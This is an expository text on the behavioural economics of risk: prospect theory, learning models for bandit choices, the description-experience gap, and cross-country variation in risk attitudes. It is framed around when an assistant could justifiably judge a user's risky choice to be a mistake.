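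Violations of independence also occur with smaller sums and among people experienced with risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers a choice between a sure $25,000 and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index. The bet paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most managers (68%) chose the sure sum. In a second problem, both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. This time, 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Overall, 53% of the managers chose the sure sum in the first problem and the $75,000 option in the second, which violates independence.

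Another pattern is the common-ratio effect, in which people choose the safer option less often when the probabilities in both options are scaled down by the same factor. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave 999 people choices such as $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. They also offered versions with every probability multiplied by 0.2, such as a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. Multiplying both expected utilities by 0.2 cannot change which is larger, but people chose the safer option 74% of the time in the original problems and 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down ones.

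### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model revises the prospect theory they published in 1979. Like expected utility theory, it multiplies values by weights and adds the results, but it defines both the values and the weights differently.

The values depend on a reference point, usually what the person has now, and outcomes count as gains or losses from it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112. When they added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose, the median rose only to $149. Someone who considered only their final position would have raised their answer by about $70, to about $182.

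The value function turns a gain or loss of x dollars into a number:

v(x) = x^α for gains
v(x) = −λ × (size of the loss)^β for losses

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less the farther the outcome is from the reference point. This makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they had the same chance of winning about $202.

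A weighting function then replaces the probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same, with a parameter δ in place of γ. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. With γ at 0.61, a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 6%, 10% gets 19%, 50% gets 42% and 90% gets 71%.

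Together, the two functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. These are the students' median valuations of a gamble for $100 or nothing:

| Probability | Average payoff | Value of winning $100 | Value of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | −$84 |

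People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. In a study of 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

The last part is the one that gives the theory its name. Weighting each probability separately, as the 1979 version did, leads to absurd results. Ten equally likely prizes between $90 and $99 would each get a weight of 0.19, or 1.86 in total, so a person would prefer this gamble to a sure $100. The 1979 theory avoided this by assuming that people first throw out obviously worse options. The 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities instead. The weight of a gain is

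w(probability of winning at least this much) − w(probability of winning more than this)

and losses work the same way, starting from the worst. If a gamble has only gains, the weights then always add up to 1.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. The player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Each face has a probability of 0.167. With the median parameters from the 1992 experiment (α and β of 0.88, λ of 2.25, γ of 0.61 and δ of 0.69), the weights are 0.24 for the $6 win, 0.10 for the $4 win, 0.08 for the $2 win, 0.23 for the $5 loss, 0.12 for the $3 loss and 0.10 for the $1 loss. The gains contribute about 1.6 and the losses about −3.1, so the total value is about −1.4. The model therefore predicts that the player would decline the game, although it pays 50 cents on average, and would pay about 60 cents to avoid playing.

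The same parameters reproduce the common-ratio effect. They give a sure $23 a higher value than an 80% chance of $30 (15.8 against 12.1). When both probabilities are divided by five, the 16% chance of $30 has a higher value than the 20% chance of $23 (4.7 against 4.1).

### Scoring the $35 choice

For the choice between $35 and an even chance of $80, the calculation is short:

value of the sure sum = 35^0.88 ≈ 22.8
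value of the gamble = w(0.5) × 80^0.88 ≈ 0.42 × 47.3 ≈ 19.9

The model predicts that the person takes the $35, because their certainty equivalent for the gamble is about $29.90. If they used the true probability, the gamble would score 0.5 × 47.3 ≈ 23.6, making it worth about $36.40 to them, more than the sure sum.

So the curved value function alone would not lead this person to take the $35, and their choice depends on the weight of 0.42. If that weight reflects their preferences, an override costs them about $5.10. If the weight is a misjudgement of the odds and only the curve reflects their preferences, an override gains them about $1.40. By the threshold rule, the assistant would have to be about 79% sure that the weight is an error before overriding, even if overriding had no other drawbacks.

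### Fitting the parameters

Tversky and Kahneman had each of the 25 students spend three one-hour sessions at a computer, choosing between gambles and sure amounts. For each gamble, the student first compared it with seven sure amounts, and a second, finer list then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The students did this for 56 gambles and answered eight further problems, six of which mixed gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman then searched for the parameters that best fitted each student's answers. They published the median of each parameter, so perhaps none of the 25 students had all five values. Researchers still use these medians as a default. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026), for example, uses them for simulated humans who play games against AI agents. How far real people depart from the medians matters a great deal for an assistant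 that serves one person.

Individual answers are also unreliable. When the students valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman warned that estimating such a complex model is problematic, because a poor fit may result from the formula chosen for a curve rather than from the theory.

If the data are choices instead of prices, the model also needs a rule for errors, usually noisy rationality. Researchers look for the parameters, including the noise, that make the observed choices most probable. With a noise of $5 on certainty equivalents, the median person takes the $35 about 73% of the time, compared with about 43% for the same person without the probability distortion. Seeing the person choose the $35 once therefore multiplies the odds of probability distortion by only 1.7.

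Noise can also produce the patterns that a theory is meant to explain. Someone who follows expected utility, but compares utilities with some noise, might pick the safer option 74% of the time. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.2 cuts the difference in expected utility to a fifth, so this person's choices become more random and they pick the safer option only about 55% of the time. That is a bigger drop than the 15 points in the experiment. Bernheim and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such comparisons are a valid test of expected utility. Noise explains the money managers' choices less easily. The difference in expected utility was the same in both of their problems, so this kind of noise predicts equal shares, but the share choosing the safer option fell from 68% to 23%.

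### Which theory predicts best

Several theories compete with prospect theory, including regret theory, in which people weigh what they would have got from the other option. Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri (2021) point out in *The description–experience gap* that the theories' predictions overlap so much that it is hard to choose between them from behaviour alone. Small experiments made this harder because they often used gambles designed to demonstrate one theory.

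Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with close to 10,000 pairs of gambles. They wrote the competing theories as neural networks, so that each theory fixed how the utility and weighting curves combined, but the curves could take whatever shape fitted the data best. The resulting curves resembled those psychologists had proposed from much smaller experiments. But models that scored each gamble separately did worse than those in which a gamble's value depended on the alternative. Their new model has two utility curves and two weighting curves, and the pair of gambles determines how much each one counts.

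This makes it harder to interpret a fitted weighting curve as a preference. Someone who wanted to treat a 50% chance as if it were 42% should want to do so whatever the other options were. A weight that changes with the alternative looks more like a by-product of how people compare options. It is not necessarily an error, though, since some people may care about regret.

Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues presented in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, goes further toward pure prediction. It is one of Meta's Llama language models, trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of people it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. An assistant could use such a model to forecast that its user will take the $35. But Centaur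 was trained to reproduce slips, biases and tastes alike, and it has no separate parameter for any of them, so it helps less than prospect theory in deciding whether to override the user, even though it predicts choices better.

### Gambles with the risk taken out

One way to test whether the pattern is a taste for risk is to remove the risk and see if the pattern remains. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 with $25 and 10 with nothing. Under one rule, the computer opened a box at random and paid what was in it, a gamble with a 90% chance of $25. Under the other, it paid the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50. Oprea calls this riskless version a deterministic mirror. Valuing it at anything but $22.50 is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

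People valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, and apparent loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one task tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the pattern in gambles but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of people's apparent attitude to risk is a response to complexity. On this account, working out what a mixture of payoffs is worth takes effort, so people use a rough shortcut, and its errors produce these patterns. If so, Oprea argues, policymakers should not respect the pattern as a preference. People may still have real attitudes to risk, in Oprea's view, but valuations of gambles do not reliably reveal them.

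Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed confusing instructions. Three quarters of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. According to the blog Data Colada, which summarises the reanalysis, 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

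Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that their error rate dropped sharply as they went along. Among those who made no mistakes, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts for gambles, and the correlation between valuations of mirrors and gambles remained about as strong.

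The mean is weak evidence here, however. Answers for a 10% chance of $25 can range up to $25, so someone who picks at random will usually overvalue that gamble and, for the same reason, undervalue a 90% chance. As Data Colada explains, a minority of careless answers can produce the whole fourfold pattern, and people who are careless with both gambles and mirrors can produce the correlation. Oprea also found the strongest pattern among people who decided quickly and inconsistently, but takes this as a sign of shortcuts. Both sides regard those answers as errors, but they disagree about how common such errors are in ordinary choices between gambles, where the instructions are simpler. Experiments with plain either-or choices have not resolved the dispute. Oprea cites one by Vieider in which people treated mirrors and gambles almost identically, while Data Colada describes one by Wu that found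 large differences.

Bernheim and colleagues ran a test to separate confusion from other causes of cautious choices. In their riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a sum such as 0.8 × $30. Before or after choosing, people filled in a table with the odds and payment for each ticket, which showed whether they understood that there was no risk. Among those who did, risk aversion and the common-ratio effect were much weaker in the riskless tasks, but both stayed strong in the real gambles. People who filled in the tables correctly for a gamble chose the safe option more often than those who did not (75% against 67%). This suggests that much of the caution is either a preference or an error that arises only with risk. The tables would not reveal every error, since many people who completed them correctly still chose the smaller sum in a riskless task. The experiment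 also had no gambles with losses, so it provides little evidence about loss aversion.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but disputes that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky called the theory's departures from expected utility "normatively unacceptable" in 1979, and derived them from general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, that apply well beyond gambling. On this view, complexity helps explain probability weighting but does not replace it. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, likewise says that the 2024 paper does not reject prospect theory as a description but is about what the theory describes.

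Wakker and Oprea therefore agree that a distorted probability is a poor guide to what is good for the person, which is the point that matters most to an assistant. The evidence from Bernheim and colleagues is a reason to be careful about applying this to every safe choice, because a person can be cautious about gambles without misjudging them. An assistant that attributed the $35 entirely to probability distortion would be relying on the most contested part of the evidence for a gain of about $1.40.

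Participants in all of these experiments are told the odds. Garcia and colleagues report that when people learn payoffs from experience instead, the distortion of probabilities tends to reverse, so that they give rare outcomes too little weight.

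## How people choose when they must learn the payoffs

Someone choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds knows only what each machine has paid so far, so they have no stated probabilities to distort. Psychologists usually model this as learning followed by choosing, then add terms for the ways real players depart from the simple model.

### A running estimate and a noisy choice

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give the standard model. The player keeps an estimate of what each machine pays. After every pull, the estimate moves part of the way toward the latest payoff:

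new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the surprise, which psychologists call the prediction error. The learning rate lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a player has a learning rate of 0.3 and thinks a machine pays 40 cents on average. If it pays $1, the estimate rises to 58 cents, and if it pays nothing, the estimate falls to 28 cents.

The player chooses by noisy rationality, using the estimates in place of true values. If the noise, β, is 10 cents and the player estimates that the other machine pays 50 cents, they return to the first machine 69% of the time after the win and 10% of the time after the loss.

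With a fixed learning rate, older payoffs count for less. At a rate of 0.3, the latest payoff makes up 30% of the estimate, the one before it 21% and the one before that 15%. This suits a machine whose odds drift. If the odds never change, the player should weight every payoff equally, which means lowering the learning rate with each new payoff. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) derives the ideal rate for machines that pay a fixed prize or nothing. If the player starts out considering every win probability equally likely, the rate is 1/(n + 3), where n is the number of payoffs already seen from that machine. That is 1/3 on the first pull and 1/12 on the tenth.

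### Good news, bad news and habit

The most common addition is a pair of learning rates, one for payoffs above the estimate and another for payoffs below it:

new estimate = old estimate + (good-news rate or bad-news rate) × (payoff − old estimate)

This alone can produce an apparent taste for risk. Take a machine that pays $80 half the time and nothing otherwise. The estimate settles around

$80 × good-news rate / (good-news rate + bad-news rate)

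A player who learns equally fast from good and bad news ends up valuing the risky machine at $40. One who learns twice as fast from good news ends up near $53, and one who learns twice as fast from bad news ends up near $27. If the other machine always pays $35, the player who values the risky one at $53 looks like a risk-taker and the player who values it at $27 looks cautious, though both want only the most money.

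Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2021, *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences*) looked for this mechanism and a curved utility function in 51 people, who learned by trial and error which options paid or cost them ¥0, ¥10 or ¥20. People with relatively high learning rates for good news chose the risky option more often, as did people whose fitted utility gave extra weight to large gains. Together, the two measures explained about two thirds of the variation in risk-taking between people. In Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues (2026, *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk*), 47 people bet 50 cents a time on whether their card would beat a hidden one. The model with two learning rates fitted 31 of the 47 better than any other model tested.

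Another addition is habit. The model keeps a second running number for each machine, which rises toward 1 when the player picks that machine and falls toward 0 when they don't:

new habit = old habit + habit rate × (1 if chosen, 0 if not − old habit)
P(machine) ∝ exp(estimate / β + habit weight × habit)

People who choose out of habit tend to repeat a choice whatever it paid. People who learn faster from good news than from bad also tend to repeat choices, because disappointments barely lower their estimate of the option they chose, so the two can produce very similar data. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated players with habit and equal learning rates, and a model without a habit term wrongly reported a good-news bias. When the simulated players had a good-news bias instead, a model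 that assumed equal learning rates wrongly reported habit. They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two versions. The model without habit found a good-news bias, which disappeared once the model included a habit that built up over several choices. Two earlier studies had reported the bias, and adding habit to the model removed it in one dataset but not the other.

Godara simulated ideal learners with no bias and no habit, whose learning rate fell as evidence accumulated. Fitting a model with fixed learning rates still made them appear to have a good-news bias. It also made them appear to have a confirmation bias, learning more from wins on the machine they chose and from losses on the one they passed up. An ideal learner switches less over time, and a model with fixed rates can reproduce that only by making the rates unequal. *Learning From Success or Failure?* reports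 the same pattern in people playing a card-deck gambling task. The bias remained after a correction for habit but disappeared when learning rates could change over time. However, the simpler model fitted 55 players better and the more flexible one fitted 54 better, so neither model was clearly better overall.

Players may also arrive with different expectations. Someone who expects a lot is disappointed by the first few payoffs, but a model that sets everyone's initial expectations to zero counts those payoffs as good news. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) argue in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* that this partly explains why studies disagree even about whether people learn more from good news or bad. A meta-analysis cited by Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* detected both unequal learning rates and habit,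 so the good-news effect is probably real but smaller than the early fits implied.

A good-news bias doesn't always hurt the player, either. In simulations from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, players with a stronger good-news bias found the better option more often, especially when even that option paid only 40% of the time. An assistant that "corrected" such a player's learning rates could leave them worse off.

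### Choosing in order to find out

In the basic model, a player tries a machine with a lower estimate only through noise. This is random exploration, and it takes no account of how much the player already knows about each machine. Directed exploration adds a bonus for uncertainty:

P(machine) ∝ exp((estimate + bonus weight × uncertainty about the estimate) / β)

Uncertainty can be measured by the standard error of the payoff estimate or, more crudely, by the time since the player last tried the machine. More noise makes choices less sensitive to the estimates overall, while an uncertainty bonus shifts choices toward the machine the player knows less about. Offering two machines with equal estimates but different histories can therefore distinguish the bonus from noise.

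How large the bonus should be depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose one machine pays $1 with a probability that the player knows is 55%, and another is untried, with every win probability equally likely. For a single pull, the familiar machine is better, at 55 cents against 50. With two pulls left, the player can try the new machine and return to the familiar one if it pays nothing. The first pull is then worth 50 cents on average. The second is worth 67 cents after a win and 55 cents after a loss, which are equally likely, so the total is about $1.11, against $1.10 for using the familiar machine twice. With three pulls left, trying the new machine first is worth $1.725, against $1.65 for using only the familiar one.

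If the player also sees what the other machine would have paid, exploring gains them nothing, and Godara shows that the best policy is to pick the machine with the higher estimate each time. An assistant that can show both payoffs therefore removes the main good reason for picking the machine that looks worse.

Researchers seldom know beforehand which of these terms they need to model a group of players. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* compares 21 models of how 31 men played a four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs for 300 rounds. Each model pairs a learning rule with a choice rule. Simulated tests of assistants usually replace such models with an idealized strategy, like staying after a win and switching after a loss.

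### Payoffs judged against the local range

So far a payoff of $1 has counted as $1 wherever it came from. But people seem to judge payoffs against the other payoffs available at the time. One formula for this is range scaling:

scaled payoff = (payoff − lowest payoff in this setting) / (highest − lowest)

Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri tested it in 2021 with an experiment that Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, describe and reanalyse. People learned about symbols in pairs. In some pairs, one symbol paid 10 points 75% of the time and the other paid 10 points 25% of the time. In the rest, the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point. Since 10 points and 1 point are each the highest payoff in their own pair, both scale to 1:

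| Option | True average | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Within each original pair, scaling leads to the right choice. But if an experimenter then offers the 25% chance of 10 points against the 75% chance of 1 point, someone who remembers only the scaled values prefers the second and gives up 1.75 points on average.

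The experiment had 800 participants, 100 in each of eight versions. The versions differed in whether people saw the payoff of the symbol they had not chosen, what feedback they got in the later test, and whether the pairs came in blocks or mixed together. Everyone made 120 learning choices and then 120 test choices with the symbols in new pairs.

During learning, people picked the better symbol 71% of the time in the 10-point pairs and 67% of the time in the 1-point pairs. The small difference is a sign of scaling. If people chose on the true averages, with enough noise to be right 71% of the time when the averages differed by 5 points, they would be right only about 52% of the time when the averages differed by half a point. In the critical test, they chose the 25% chance of 10 points only 42% of the time, significantly less than half. The same rough calculation gives about 58% for unscaled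 learning and about 31% for full scaling, so the typical player seems to scale only partly. Individuals varied a great deal.

After learning the payoffs, people even tend to choose a symbol that yields 0 or −1 over one that yields +1 or 0 if the first was the better of its original pair and the second was the worse of its own. This effect of context also seems to be general. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports consistent range scaling across eleven countries, though risk aversion varied.

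Molinaro and Collins explain these results differently. In their goal model, people get a reward for picking the best option available, as well as the points, and learn from a mixture of the two. This model was the best fit for 34% of the 800 participants, compared with 19% for range scaling. The two models differ most in how they value middle options. If three symbols pay about 14, 50 and 86 points, range scaling values the middle one halfway between the other two, while in the goal model it earns no reward for being the best. Molinaro and Collins ran an experiment with sets like this and replicated it, and the goal model again fitted better.

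An assistant has good grounds for correcting a player who picks the 1-point option in the new pair because its symbol did well in an old comparison. This holds even if winning the comparison is part of what people want, since the 25% chance of 10 points is the better option in the new pair, and choosing it would satisfy that goal as well as earn more points. The grounds for correction are stronger if the assistant put the two options side by side.

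### Stated odds and learned odds

People often avoid a gamble when someone tells them the odds and accept it when they learn the odds by trying. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. In an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, described in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), one group read a description of a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Another group sampled both options as often as they liked and then made one paid choice. The second group chose the gamble much more often than the first. When the same amounts were losses, the second group chose the gamble much less often than the first.

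One cause is that people draw small samples. Suppose the choice is between a sure $3 and a 10% chance of $32, which is worth $3.20 on average. Of the people who try the gamble five times, 59% never see it pay, and they would reject it even if they weighed their evidence perfectly. People who read the odds tend to overvalue the gamble instead. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, they would value it at about $4.74.

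Larger samples reduce the gap, but Garcia and colleagues report that incomplete sampling explains only part of it. Recency probably explains some of the rest. When a player with a learning rate of 0.3 watches the same gamble for hundreds of rounds, their estimate jumps after each win and then decays. It has usually dropped below $3 after four blanks in a row, and wins come only once in ten rounds on average. The estimate is therefore too low on nearly two thirds of the rounds, even though it is correct on average. Incomplete sampling and recency both have the strongest effect when events are rare, and a meta-analysis summarised by Oba and colleagues found that the gap is most robust when the rare outcome is very unlikely.

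Rare events can't fully explain the gap, because Ludvig and Spetch found it in choices that had none. Their participants chose between doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal chances. Two more doors did the same with losses. The computer made the first few outcomes of each risky door half good and half bad, so an unlucky start could not explain the results. The same people also chose between written versions of these options. They avoided the written gamble for gains and accepted it for losses, but did the reverse with the doors. The difference remained in a second experiment that gave no feedback during the test, which makes the excitement of winning an unlikely cause.

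Garcia and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the reversal: people may remember extreme outcomes best, or learn more from payoffs that beat their expectations. The first explanation fits the door results well, since 40 was the best possible outcome and −40 the worst. If both come to mind too easily, the risky door looks better than it is for gains and worse than it is for losses. But the reversal does not always occur. Oba and colleagues gave people a similar choice between a sure ¥10 and an even chance of ¥20 or nothing, also learned by trial and error. People took the risk 37% of the time for gains and 49% for losses, so they gambled more over losses, as people do when the gambles are described to them.

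### Caution produced by bad luck

Learning by trial can also make people avoid risk even if they don't dislike it. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided even cold ones.

Suppose a safe machine always pays 50 cents, and a risky one pays $1.20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 60 cents. The player cares only about the average, has a learning rate of 0.3, always picks the machine with the higher estimate, and starts with the correct estimates. If the first pull of the risky machine pays nothing, its estimate falls to 42 cents. The player moves to the safe machine and never returns, because they get no new information about the risky one. If the first pull wins, they stay longer, but three losses in a row always drive them away, and it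 takes 14 pulls on average to get such a run. Over 100 rounds, the player's expected regret is at least $8.60.

This happens because a player who overestimates a machine keeps pulling it and discovers the mistake, while one who underestimates it stays away and doesn't. Risky machines produce more very bad results, so players underestimate them more often. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to players who choose the worse-looking option less often but don't drop it.

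The effect is weaker for slow learners, because a single bad payoff changes their estimates less. With a learning rate of 0.1, the player above would keep choosing the risky option after one blank at the start, but not after two. Many participants in the experiments reported in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* had learning rates of 0.2 or lower in most tasks, which should have limited the effect, yet a majority of them were still risk averse.

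Missing information explains only part of people's reluctance to return to an improving option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports a test with options that got better or worse over time. When people saw only the payoffs from the options they chose, they made the better choice 44% of the time if the option was improving and 67% of the time if it was declining. When they also saw the payoffs they had passed up, the figures were 52% and 64%, so the difference roughly halved but did not disappear.

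The hot stove effect works against the usual neglect of rare events, because someone who has experienced a rare disaster behaves as if it were common. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* gives the example that people who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards. Whether a learner is too bold or too cautious about a rare loss depends partly on whether they have already suffered it.

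### Applying a model of stated gambles to a learner

Prospect theory takes the payoffs and probabilities of each option as its inputs. In a bandit task, the assistant may know those numbers but the player does not, and changing the model's parameters cannot fix this. Suppose a player has tried the 10% chance of $32 five times, won nothing and settled for the sure $3. A model with the median parameters values the gamble at $4.74, so an assistant using it would classify choosing the $3 as a probable slip. But the player has drawn a sensible conclusion from poor evidence, and the assistant only needs to tell them the odds.

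The error also carries over in the other direction. An assistant that watches the hot-stove player repeatedly choose a sure 50 cents over an even chance of $1.20 might fit a utility curve to those choices. If utility is money raised to a power, the power would have to be below about 0.79. Someone with that curve values an even chance of $80 at no more than about $33.30, so the assistant would conclude that the player is right to take the $35. But the player is risk-neutral, so the gamble is worth $40 to them.

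To avoid both errors, an assistant has to keep track of what the player has seen, because the same person facing the same machines may reasonably choose differently on round 5 and round 50. Telling the player the odds fills the gap in their knowledge, but it also means they choose from a description instead of from experience, which brings back probability weighting. Garcia and colleagues report that this distortion fades when people who are told the odds also see the result of each choice. Stating the odds of only one option may create a new problem because, according to the French research agency's summary of its *RANGE Project*, people give too little weight to what they have learned about an option when the alternative comes with a description.

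## How much risk attitudes and biases differ between people

Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters come from 25 students. An assistant shares decisions with one person, who may be far from the median and may choose differently in another task or another month. Researchers have measured variation between countries, between people in the same country, and within a single person.

### Learned and described choices in eleven countries

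People who have learned the value of options in pairs often later prefer a 75% chance of 1 point to a 25% chance of 10 points, because the first was the better option in its original pair. Nearly all the evidence for this error had come from rich Western countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, repeated the experiment in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. They recruited 623 people and kept 561 for analysis, about 50 per country. The average age was 24, and nearly all had been to university.

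As in the original experiment, participants made 120 learning choices and then 120 test choices with the symbols in new pairs. After each learning choice, they saw both symbols' payoffs, but they got no feedback in the test. Finally, they chose between written lotteries 32 times. These lotteries included the new pairs again, with every prize and probability stated. The table shows how often people chose the option with the higher average payoff.

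| Better option | Worse option | Learned by trial | Odds stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 25% chance of 1 point | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 points | 75% chance of 1 point | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 75% chance of 1 point | 33% | 60% |

In the last row, which is the critical test, people in all eleven countries chose the better option less than half the time when they had learned the values and more than half the time when they read the odds. In the middle row, both symbols had been the better one of their pair, so someone who remembered only values scaled to the local range would choose at random. People chose nearly at random, although each wrong choice earned them 6.75 fewer points on average.

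Risk aversion cannot explain the error, since the same people usually chose correctly when they could read the odds. Neglecting rare events is also an unlikely cause. To prefer the 75% chance of 1 point, someone who took the points at face value would have to give a 25% chance less than a tenth of the weight of a 75% chance. The true ratio is a third, and Anlló and colleagues note that experiments and meta-analyses have commonly found much smaller distortions.

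For the learned choices, a statistical model that ignored nationality did far better than one that included it. In the written lotteries, however, preferences differed between countries. Anlló and colleagues described each person by a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a 10-point prize, and the median was 0.28 in Chile and 0.62 in Israel. A person at 0.28 values the prize at 2.8 points, so they would choose a certain 1 point over a chance of winning 10 unless that chance was above about 36%. At 0.62, the threshold is about 16%.

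An assistant could therefore expect people in any of these countries to make the error with learned values, but it could not apply one country's estimate of risk aversion to another. The study sampled 50 young, educated people per country, mostly from a single large city, so it could have missed modest differences in the learned choices. Anlló and colleagues say their sample is not diverse enough to show that the error is universal.

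### Prospect theory around the world

The direction of the effects in prospect theory is much the same across countries. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and the sums. The 20 either-or choices in the 1979 paper formed 13 comparisons in which people's choices contradicted expected utility theory. The new study replicated 94% of the individual results and 12 of the 13 comparisons, though some effects were smaller.

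A replication of this kind shows which way most people lean but shows little about how strongly. The framing effect, a much-studied bias, varies considerably in size. Its standard test asks people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain programme, but when the same outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found that the share of risky choices and the size of the framing effect differed substantially between nations.

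In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) estimated the parameters of prospect theory for 2,939 students in 30 countries. Each student valued 28 real-money gambles (14 with gains, 13 with losses and one with both), with stakes adjusted to local prices. In every country, the students' decision weights changed too little as probabilities changed, and losses counted for more than gains, but the strength of these patterns varied. American students had a loss aversion, λ, of about 1.6, and Cambodian students' was about 0.9 higher, according to the paper's supplement.

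Students in poorer countries took more risks with both gains and losses, even though richer people usually take more risks within a single country. An assistant that applied the pattern in national averages to individual users would get the relationship between income and risk-taking backwards. It could make the same mistake with any trait for which it has only national data.

### Neighbours differ more than nations

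*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker et al., 2018) describes the largest survey on the question, the Global Preference Survey. The survey covered 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a representative sample of about 1,000 in most of them. To measure risk taking, interviewers offered five hypothetical choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger one. Each answer set the next sure sum, which narrowed the estimate of the person's certainty equivalent, the sure sum they valued as much as the gamble. People also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The survey weights the two measures nearly equally because that combination best predicted choices for real money in an earlier experiment.

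More than three quarters of country pairs differed significantly in average risk taking, but only 9% of the total variation was between countries. The other 91% was between people in the same country, though some of that is noise in their answers. Correcting for this noise raises the share between countries to between 15% and 18% if two measurements of the same person have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, which Falk and colleagues consider typical, and only to 27% if the correlation is as low as 0.33.

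L'Haridon and Vieider found a larger role for countries in some parameters. Country explained over 30% of the variation in loss aversion and in sensitivity to probabilities, but only 13% in how pessimistic people were about winning. Their statistical model separates noise from lasting differences, and students at large universities probably differ less from each other than whole populations do. Both would raise the share of variation that country explains.

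A few facts about a person reveal surprisingly little about their attitude to risk. In the Global Preference Survey, women were less willing to take risks than men in 95% of countries, by 0.17 standard deviations overall. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman only about 55% of the time. L'Haridon and Vieider found that adding students' age, sex, height, grades and subject of study barely improved on knowing their country.

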